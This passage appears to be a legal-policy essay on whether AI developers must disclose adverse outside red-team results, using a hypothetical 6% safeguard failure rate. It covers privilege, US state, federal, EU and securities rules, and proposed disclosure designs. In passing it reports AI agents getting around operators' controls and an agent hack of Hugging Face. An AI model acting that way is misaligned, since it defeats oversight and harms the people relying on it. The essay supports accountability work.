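Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt with privilege more directly than the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which do not address whether disclosure waives it. The Act let the attorney general demand developers' documentation and provided that handing over privileged material would not waive the protection. Legislators postponed it before it took effect. Even as first passed, it covered AI systems that help decide matters such as jobs, loans and housing, so it would not have applied to E's test.

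### Whistleblowers

California prohibits a developer from using a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from warning the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. If an employee proves that such a warning contributed to the developer punishing them, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so anyway. Illinois has a similar ban on silencing and retaliation.

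Both laws define a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but neither says who the employer must be. An engineer at E could argue that the definition covers her because her job is to assess such risks, and that D therefore may not use its contract with E to silence her. But the surrounding rules require notices in the developer's workplace and an internal channel for complaints, which suggests that the legislatures had the developer's own staff in mind. An evaluator's engineer would be unwise to rely on the broader reading without legal advice.

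Federal securities law covers more people. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from telling the agency about a possible securities violation. The rule would ordinarily protect E's engineer if D had misled investors about its safeguards. But it exempts certain agreements about information from a client's legal representation. If L hired E, D could claim that exemption, so commissioning an evaluation under privilege may weaken one of the few protections that cover an evaluator's staff.

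The EU's whistleblower rules, which have applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2026, expressly cover people who work for a company's contractors. They too leave legal privilege intact.

### The European Union

The EU requires much more disclosure to a regulator. Its AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Providers of the most powerful models must carry out adversarial testing, keep documentation of their evaluations and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

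A voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. Companies that sign it must send the AI Office a report on each of the most powerful models, normally by release, with their evaluation results and samples of the model's inputs and outputs. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model resembles one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator can be found. MINT Research, citing the Institute, notes that signatories must give these evaluators adequate access, information and time.

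The Code covers cyber risks that the American state laws leave out. Every signatory must assess the risk of its models helping with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, whether or not a human attacker is involved. If E's 18 successes would help with such attacks, D should tell the AI Office about them.

The Code is weaker on evaluators' own reports. Signatories must send the AI Office any that are available, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. D could therefore cite its contract with E as a reason not to attach E's report, though it would still have to describe the results. For the public, signatories need only publish a summary where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

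### Privilege under EU law

If the Commission demanded E's report, D's American privilege would not be enough to protect it. EU institutions apply their own, narrower rule, which the European Court of Justice confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* (2010). In 2003, Commission officials investigating a suspected cartel searched offices in England belonging to the chemical company Akzo Nobel and its subsidiary Akcros. They copied two emails between Akcros's general manager and an in-house lawyer at Akzo, a member of the Dutch bar, and the companies claimed privilege over the emails.

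The Court rejected the claim. Under EU law, privilege covers communications with an independent lawyer for the client's defence, and an in-house lawyer does not count as independent. The Court thought that in-house lawyers' economic dependence on their employer and close ties to it made it harder for them to resist its wishes, even though in-house lawyers must also follow professional rules. An earlier case, *AM & S* (1982), had also limited the privilege to lawyers entitled to practise in a member state.

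That limit matters even more to D than the exclusion of in-house lawyers, because L is an American law firm. L's advice memo might not be privileged in Brussels unless lawyers qualified in Europe had handled the work. E's report would have an even weaker claim to privilege. In the same litigation, a lower EU court accepted that a document prepared for a lawyer could be privileged, but only if the client drew it up exclusively to seek legal advice for its defence. But D also wanted E's report to help it decide whether to release the model.

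These judgments come from competition law. The AI Act requires the Commission to adopt procedural rules for fining providers of general-purpose models, but its articles on information requests and confidentiality contain no separate rule on privilege. Unless the procedural rules provide otherwise, the competition cases are the best guide.

Since most American courts reject selective waiver, D should give E's report to the AI Office only in response to a binding demand, and only after objecting to it.

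### Misleading customers and investors

Even where D need not disclose the 6%, the law restricts what else it can say. All three frontier laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. They also prohibit large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. California's penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. Only the states' attorneys general can enforce these rules, so the hospital could not sue under them.

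In the biological version of the case, D could not lawfully announce that its safeguards met the 2% limit after reading E's report, even if the report were privileged. Privilege could make the violation harder to prove, because the attorney general might not be able to obtain the report. The crime-fraud exception would help the attorney general only if the lawyers' work had furthered the deception.

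These statutes probably would not cover D's advertisement that its safeguards stop 99% of network attacks, but ordinary consumer-protection law would, because it prohibits deceptive claims about any product. *Incumbent Advantage*, from the newsletter AI Central, reports that on September 30, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, partly over their disclosure practices. According to the newsletter, the agency also plans to demand testimony from METR.

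Investors have stronger protection. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits untrue statements of important facts, and omissions that make other statements misleading, in connection with buying or selling securities. It covers private companies that sell shares as well as listed ones. But it does not create a general duty to disclose, and in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over pure silence under the rule's ban on misleading statements. D could therefore say nothing about its safeguards, but if it told investors that outside experts had confirmed them, it could not hide the 6% figure.

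Under the Ninth Circuit's decision in *In re Alphabet* (2021), a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has materialised. According to the shareholders' complaint, Google discovered in 2018 that a software fault had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. Its legal and policy staff wrote a memo warning that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The court allowed claims over that statement to go ahead.

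By the same reasoning, D should not warn investors that its safeguards "could" prove inadequate when it knows they have failed its own test. L's involvement would not excuse D, just as the involvement of lawyers did not excuse Alphabet. D's best defence would be that the result was too minor to matter to investors, especially if it had repaired the safeguards before release. That defence would be weaker if the failure threatened to delay an important product.

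If D listed its shares on a stock exchange, its silence would be riskier. SEC rules require a prospectus to describe the main risks of the investment, and buyers can sue if the prospectus leaves out an important fact the rules require. D might have to disclose that its safeguards had serious known weaknesses, though not necessarily the figure or the name of the evaluator.

### Federal testing

The US government tests some models before release, but the arrangement is voluntary and mostly secret. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The administration finished a framework for these reviews by early August and kept it private. The White House met that month with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller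 AI labs aren't happy*).

Neither the government nor a company has to release the results of a review or say whether the company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

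The government's testing centre has also become less open. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on AI systems had stopped. Two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think the change could bring it more money and influence.

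California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal government entity. If D's testing agreement with the government were such a contract and barred D from revealing the testers' findings, D could argue that SB 53 did not require it to summarise them. Outsiders cannot judge that argument while the agreement's terms remain private. The exception would not cover E's result, which D obtained separately.

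Federal agencies have also issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, including notifying the government. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they concern AI agents that get around their operators' controls without being told to. They do not apply here because E's testers deliberately got around D's safeguards.

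### The White House accord

The "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, mentions evaluators directly but does not require publication. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

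The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding. The Associated Press found that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's wording that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

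If D had signed the accord and counted E's test as its outside evaluation, the board committee should see the 6% result. This could stop D's managers from hiding the result from the board. Counting the test this way would also weaken D's privilege claim, just as a testing requirement in D's own safety policy would.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would replace some of these voluntary arrangements with law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it in July 2026 with five original cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements that vary by developer size.

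Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, says the government would license competing organisations to verify whether developers had adequately reduced catastrophic risk, and could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proved unreliable. Fathom wants Congress to add more ways for the government to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. OpenAI has backed the idea of mandatory independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

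The bill has not become law. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. A national standard could also replace stricter state rules, since the sponsors want to avoid having different rules in each state.

### Which rules would reach the 6%

Suppose D releases the model in December 2026 without repairing the safeguards. The table gives the likely answers for E's actual test and for the biological version.

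| Rule | Instructions for network attacks | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not covered | D must summarise the result if the test was under its framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Not yet in force, and probably not covered | The same duty as in California for releases from January 2027 |
| Illinois audit | Not yet in force, and probably not covered | From 2028, an auditor checks whether D met its duties |
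| EU Code of Practice, if D signed it and offers the model in the EU | D reports the result to the AI Office if it shows a risk of large-scale attacks | D reports the result to the AI Office |
| Consumer and securities law | D may not make claims that the result contradicts | The same |
| Federal reviews and the White House accord | No legal duty | No legal duty |

In the original case, D might therefore have to tell only one regulator, in Brussels, about the result. The California hospital would have no right to the result until it sued.

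D's duties are less clear if it repairs the safeguards and releases only the version that scored 1%. California requires summaries of assessments of "the frontier model", and D could argue that E's first test was of a different version. A state attorney general could reply that repairing the safeguards does not create a new model, and that a summary giving only the 1% score would mislead readers about how D reached it. In the biological case, D would be safest reporting both results and explaining the repair. California and Illinois encourage disclosures beyond the legal minimum, but none of the three state laws specifies whether a passing retest lets a developer omit the earlier failure.

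## What disclosure duties should apply

Current law might require D to report E's 6% result to one regulator in Brussels, or might not require D to report it at all. The table describes five alternatives, each as a careful supporter might draft it. Most of the deadlines come from laws on chemicals, drugs and auditing, but some are shorter because AI models change faster than what those laws cover.

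| Design | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Who learns of the 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and voluntary practice | A promise D has made to an evaluator, customer or insurer | Whatever the contract sets | Whoever D made the promise to |
| Report the finding, protect the advice | D, or anyone working for it, obtains a result suggesting that a safeguard fails its limit | 30 days, or before release if sooner | A regulator, which can publish it |
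| Regulator only | The same | The same, then 90 days for repairs | A regulator, and the public if D doesn't make the repairs |
| Registration | A decision to run a test | Before the first attempt, with results 30 days after the last | Anyone who reads the register |
| Publication by default | The end of an outside evaluation | Release day, or up to 90 days for a model already on sale | Everyone |

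### Leaving publication to contracts

Supporters of this design can accept that today's contracts should change. D could sign standard terms that let evaluators publish their conclusions, and buyers could insist on them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules and decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) proposes that developers also promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test their models in good faith. None of the seven developers it reviewed offered comprehensive protection of this kind. If D made that promise, outside researchers could look for D's weakness without its permission.

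Competition might prompt further disclosure through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose three developers have failure rates of 1%, 3% and 6%, and none has published its rate. Buyers can only assume the average, about 3.3%, so the best developer gains by publishing. Buyers then assume an average of 4.5% for the other two, so the second developer publishes as well. Buyers can then infer that the third developer has the highest rate, even if it publishes nothing.

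This design works only if buyers know that each developer has a result to publish. When a developer's lawyer orders the test under privilege, the developer can let buyers believe that nobody has measured the failure rate. Doing so breaks no rule, which makes this design the easiest to evade.

A more basic objection is that the people at risk may not be customers. If a criminal uses D's model to attack a hospital, the hospital may never have bought anything from D, so it had no chance to bargain for E's report. Supporters can answer that the hospital can sue and that the threat of damages will make D careful, but privilege can keep the hospital from proving what D knew. Contracts can usefully give evaluators more than the law requires, but they protect outsiders poorly.

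### Reporting the finding while protecting the advice

American chemical companies have had a duty of this kind since 1977. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires any company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical to "immediately inform" the EPA if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. Under the EPA's 2003 guidance, *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance*, companies have 30 days to report and should not wait for conclusive proof.

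EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e) Reporting Guide* (1991) applies the duty to report to draft reports and to results passed on by telephone. A company is responsible for what its employees and agents learn, so under a similar AI law D's 30 days would start when E reported to L, even if nobody at D had read the report. D could not avoid the duty by asking L to keep the result to itself, because EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)* states that intentionally avoiding information is no excuse.

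Section 8(e) makes no exception for studies that lawyers order. *The Importance of Evaluating Information Acquired in Litigation for Regulatory Reporting Purposes* (Culleen, 2006) warned companies that what they learn from experts retained for a lawsuit might be reportable. The EPA's clearest guidance on what must be reported from lawyers' work concerns a separate law on pesticides. Its *Pesticide Registration Notice 2000-8* (2000) says that companies need not report a lawyer's professional legal judgment, but must report the underlying facts if they meet the ordinary criteria. Companies may also have to report the conclusions of experts the lawyer hired. The notice adds that they cannot avoid reporting by "putting attorneys in the front lines of their information gathering apparatus".

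Under that model, L's memo would stay private. D would report that 18 of 300 attempts succeeded, which version E tested, and how E tested it. D would probably also report E's view of why the safeguards failed.

It is less certain that such a rule would survive a privilege claim. Pesticide makers challenged the rule that applies to them, and Robertson (2002), in *American Crop Protection Ass'n v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, upheld it but left privilege undecided because no company had made a concrete claim. He discussed an earlier prosecution of a company that had submitted one favourable toxicology report and withheld three unfavourable analyses of the same test. He doubted that the three would have any protection outside a lawsuit, even if lawyers had ordered all four reports for it. He wrote that a strategy of commissioning several studies in the hope of one good result "deserves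 no protection". D would be using the same strategy if it had L hire five evaluators and published the best result.

Robertson relied on a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. An AI statute should therefore state expressly that privilege does not excuse a developer from reporting a measurement, and that reporting it does not waive privilege over the lawyer's advice. Ideally, Congress would enact the second rule, because federal courts apply federal privilege law to federal claims and might not follow a state's version.

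The main way to evade section 8(e) is to decide that a risk is not substantial. The EPA accused DuPont of withholding, among other things, blood tests from 1981 showing that a chemical used to make Teflon could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in penalties and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects (Nakayama, 2005, *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure*). An AI law could leave less to judgement by using a numerical threshold to trigger disclosure. But the threshold could not be D's own limit alone, because D could raise that limit to 10% and report nothing.

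A disclosure duty that begins only when a company knows of a problem also rewards poor monitoring. OpenAI did not know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The EPA partly solves this problem by counting as knowledge what a prudent person in the same position could reasonably be expected to know.

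Outside laboratories have no duty to report under section 8(e), so an AI law that copied it directly would impose none on E. The EPA's guidance for employees lets a company take over their personal duty to report only if it tells them what it did with their information. If it did not pass the information on, it must remind them of their protected right to go to the EPA themselves. An AI law could remedy the gap for outside evaluators by giving E's staff the same right.

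Opponents will say that D would respond by asking fewer questions. The pesticide makers told Robertson that the rule was forcing them to limit their lawyers' investigations, but they offered no sworn evidence, and he gave the claim no weight. No company had used the EPA's procedure for requesting a waiver on privilege grounds. This lack of evidence doesn't prove that the fear was false, so a more reliable answer is to require testing before release. D then couldn't avoid the duty to report by not testing. Section 8(e) doesn't require testing, so an AI version would need to add that requirement.

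### Reporting only to a regulator

Under this design, D tells a regulator everything, and the law limits how people suing D can use those disclosures. Supporters can point to American rules on audit firms and air accidents, although both keep less secret than they first appear to.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Under section 104(g)(2) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, its criticisms of a firm's quality-control system stay private if the firm addresses them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the inspection report. Otherwise the criticisms become public, though this can take much longer than a year. In October 2011, the board published criticisms of Deloitte from a report issued in May 2008. The Act also keeps documents prepared for an inspection out of civil lawsuits.

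The 12-month rule does not cover faults in particular audits, which the board describes in the public part of its report from the start, without naming the audited company. By analogy, a criticism that D never rechecks its filters after an update could stay private while D improved its procedures. The 6% figure is more like a faulty audit, because it concerns one product that other people may already rely on.

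Air-accident law allows even less secrecy. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its accident reports, but 49 U.S.C. § 1154(b) bars their use in lawsuits for damages over the accident. The board's regulations apply this bar to reports containing its conclusions, such as the probable cause, so courts may still admit its investigators' factual reports. Passengers can therefore read the full account and prove the same facts in court, but they cannot tell the jury what the board concluded about the cause. Manufacturers and airlines take part in investigations, but may not send lawyers as their representatives.

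A defensible version for AI would borrow from both. D would report the 6% finding within 30 days, and the regulator would keep it private for up to 90 days while D made repairs. A 12-month period would be too long, because D might have replaced the model by then. The regulator should also ask for a larger retest than E's. If D did not satisfy the regulator in time, the finding would become public.

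In a lawsuit, the hospital could not obtain D's letter to the regulator or cite the regulator's opinion of D's safeguards, but it could still demand E's logs from D's own files. If sending a document to the regulator also shielded D's own copy, D could evade discovery by sending the regulator every damaging document.

The public would have to trust a regulator that might be understaffed, close to the industry or under political pressure. That is a serious objection in the United States, where the federal testing centre has stopped publishing its research. The regulator could publish how many adverse findings it received, how many developers made repairs and how long those took. These figures would let the public spot an inactive regulator without showing attackers where to look. But the hospital still would not know whether D was one of the developers that had failed.

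METR has proposed something closer to an air-accident investigation. On July 28, 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it published ideas for how outsiders could investigate such incidents, which The Decoder summarises in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies would keep systematic records of cases in which AI agents act against their developers' or users' intentions. Independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst cases, asking whether the agent deceived anyone, what in its training caused the behaviour, and whether the planned fix would address that cause.

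The investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts first. METR had already documented 44 cases of such misbehaviour across major developers, so choosing the most serious would probably take work.

E's 6% would not trigger an investigation of this kind, because E's testers deliberately got past the safeguards. A criminal's attack on the hospital probably wouldn't either, because the model would have done what its user asked. The proposal also has no legal force, so the investigators would come only if the company invited them, whereas the air-accident board can demand evidence. If Congress gave AI investigators similar powers, it could also copy the rule that lets courts hear the facts but not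 the investigators' conclusions about blame.

### Registering evaluations before they begin

Registration is meant to reveal tests that nobody outside D, L and E would otherwise know about. Since 2007, US law (42 U.S.C. § 282(j)) has required sponsors to register most drug trials beyond the earliest phase within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Sponsors must generally post the results within a year of completion, but can delay them while still seeking approval for the drug. Leading medical journals have had a stricter rule since 2005 and refuse to publish trials that weren't registered before the first patient enrolled. An AI register should likewise require registration before testing starts, because E could easily finish all 300 attempts in 21 days.

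D's register entry would name the model version, the evaluator and the danger being tested, and state the planned number of attempts, the definition of a successful attack and the 2% limit. If L hired five evaluators, the register would contain five entries. If E stopped after 50 attempts, readers would see that it had planned 300. If D later excluded 13 successes as useless to an attacker, readers could check whether the registered definition allowed that.

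Some evidence suggests that registration changes what gets reported. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, studied large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, after registration had become normal. Registration probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since existing treatments had also improved and become harder to beat.

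Sponsors often ignored the duty to post results, however. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined more than 4,200 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported about 41% on time and 64% in total, and the government had not yet fined anyone. The register did at least let researchers count the missing results.

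An AI developer could evade registration more easily than a drug company can. A drug trial needs patients, doctors and an ethics committee, any of whom may notice that it is missing from the register, while an AI safety test needs only a model and someone to attack it. The developer could run an unregistered pilot, fix what failed, and register the test only when it expected to pass. It could call the pilot "exploratory" to claim an exemption like the one drug law gives the earliest trials. To make evasion harder, evaluators could refuse unregistered work, the law could bar the developer from citing an unregistered test to customers or in its own defence, and an auditor could compare the register with the developer's records of who had used the model.

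The strongest practical objection is that developers run automated tests all day, and if they had to register all of them, nobody could find the important ones. The duty should therefore cover only outside evaluations and the internal tests that a developer uses to decide on release. Registration might also reveal unreleased products to rivals. To prevent this, D could file a sealed entry and publish only its hash, a short code computed from the text. When D opened the entry on release day, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that D had not changed the plan.

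L could describe the subject of a test in general terms, such as "misuse for network attacks", and keep its reasons for wanting the test private. L might object that even the subject reveals what worries its client, but a general description would reveal little more than a privilege log does.

### Publishing by default

The Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes openness as the starting point in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from ISED, the government department it belongs to. Evaluators would explain a test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. They would almost always give a confidence interval, which shows how much a result might vary if someone repeated the test with similar questions.

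E's 95% interval runs from about 4% to 9%, so even its lower end is above D's limit. Readers would also learn that E's testers were skilled attackers and that D had paid E through L. But the proposal is only guidance, and it includes no instructions for evaluators when a contract or a privilege claim forbids publication.

A law could settle that by requiring E to send D a draft and giving D 14 days to correct mistakes and request redactions on a short list of grounds, such as trade secrets and security. A neutral reviewer would decide any request that E disputed. An opinion column in the Financial Express argues for a reviewer with security expertise, and for keeping a record of the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any important disagreement.

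The reviewers would need to belong to an organization that developers did not control. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the accounting board, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. This nonprofit could also appoint the reviewers. Their proposal is less open than this design, since it would let auditors and companies publish a summary or redacted report and give the full version to the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators.

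D could try to evade publication by contesting every page until customers lost interest. To prevent this, the law could require the failure rate to be published on time while the reviewer considered the rest, unless disclosing the rate would itself be dangerous. D could also avoid an outside evaluation by using its own staff instead of E. The law would therefore have to extend publication by default to internal tests used for a release decision, or require at least one outside test.

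The best argument against this design is that it penalises developers who test thoroughly. If D hires expert attackers who find 6%, and a competitor hires beginners who find 1%, D's model looks worse even if its safeguards are better. The competitor then has no reason to hire better attackers. Publishing the methods would help specialists see the difference, but most buyers would probably compare only the numbers. Regulators could solve more of the problem by requiring every developer to run one common test and letting each publish results from harder tests alongside it.

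Old findings can also mislead. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions state the conditions under which they hold and lapse when those conditions change. E's first result should stay on the record, alongside the version number of the model tested and the retest result, but D should not have to present 6% as the failure rate of a model it has repaired.

### Findings that could help an attacker

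All five designs need a separate rule for dangerous information. Under the Canadian proposal, D's engineers would get the 18 successful prompts because they have to repair the safeguards. Government testers and other trusted bodies could receive the prompts under controls, and the public would get a general description that nobody could use to reconstruct the method. The proposal would also withhold a large part of any test set, because developers might train later models on it.

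The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) is a poor model here. It mostly prevents companies from keeping health and safety studies confidential, although they can protect details of how they make a chemical. Learning that a chemical causes cancer seldom makes it much easier to hurt someone, but evidence of a weakness in an AI safeguard can also show people how to exploit it.

The failure rate is usually safer to publish than the prompts. At a rate of 6%, an attacker as skilled as E's testers would need about 17 attempts on average, but most attackers would try anyway without knowing the figure. The biological version of the case is harder because, if D were still selling an unrepaired model, publishing that 18 of 300 requests for expert help with a weapon had succeeded could lead a would-be attacker to choose that model. D could then reasonably delay publishing even the failure rate, provided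 that D told the regulator at once and the regulator could make D withdraw the model.

The delay should normally end when D repairs the safeguards. But if D had published the model's weights, people could keep using copies that D could not repair. The regulator might then have to keep the finding private for years, and should reconsider that decision at fixed intervals, such as every six months.

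A broad safety exception would also give D an excuse to hide embarrassing results. D should have to identify the passage it wants to withhold, explain how it could help someone cause harm, and persuade a person outside the company. The exception should cover only that passage, and fear of a lawsuit should not count as a reason to withhold it.

### A combined duty

Several of these designs work better together. Registration shows that a test took place but does not by itself reveal the result. A duty to report the finding delivers the result, but somebody has to know that there was one. Suppose the law combined these two duties with publication on release day, and L hired E in the spring:

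- On March 1, before E's first attempt, D files a sealed entry in the register.
- On March 20, E tells L that 18 of 300 attempts succeeded. D has until April 19 to tell the regulator.
- In May, D repairs the safeguards and E repeats the test.
- On June 1, D releases the model, opens the entry and publishes both results. A reviewer has agreed that the successful prompts should stay out.

L's memo stays private throughout. The hospital can read about the weakness and the repair on June 1, and if it later sues, it can seek the logs through discovery. D can no longer keep the 6% figure secret, but it has a public record that it repaired the safeguards before anybody used them.

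The regulator-only design would still be useful for dangerous findings, and applying the rule on air-accident reports would keep the regulator's opinions about blame out of damages suits. Contracts could give evaluators deeper access than the law required. This combination would cost more than any single design, so lawmakers might reasonably start with the largest developers. It would fail if D could lawfully release a model without testing it.

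### Disagreements about fact and about values

Research could help settle several disagreements between supporters and opponents. One is how much testing developers would give up if they had to report the results. Lawmakers could get some evidence by introducing the duty for one danger first, such as network attacks, and comparing the number and length of those tests with tests for dangers not yet covered. Another is whether published failure rates attract attackers. Developers could study this by checking whether attempts to get past their safeguards increased after publication. A third is whether a regulator could keep secrets and would act on what it learned. Its record over a few years would give a better answer than anyone has now.

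Other disagreements are about values and would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose there would be ten serious attacks a year if developers published adverse findings and eight if they reported them only to a regulator, but that under regulator-only reporting most of the eight victims could not prove what the developer had known. Someone who cares mainly about preventing harm would accept regulator-only reporting, while someone who thinks victims are entitled to the evidence might not.

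People disagree over whether a company should have to supply evidence against itself. American law gives corporations no right against self-incrimination, so the objection is mostly about fairness. A developer that looks hard for problems produces evidence that can be used to sue it, while a careless competitor has nothing to hand over. People who find this unfair may prefer to limit the damages a developer owes after it reports and repairs a weakness. Others think the developer took on the duty to disclose when it chose to sell a product that could harm strangers.

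The two sides also disagree about who should bear the risk while the facts are uncertain. Opponents of disclosure want Congress to wait for proof that a disclosure requirement will not discourage testing. Supporters want developers to disclose a result like E's to the people it could affect unless they can prove that secrecy makes people safer.
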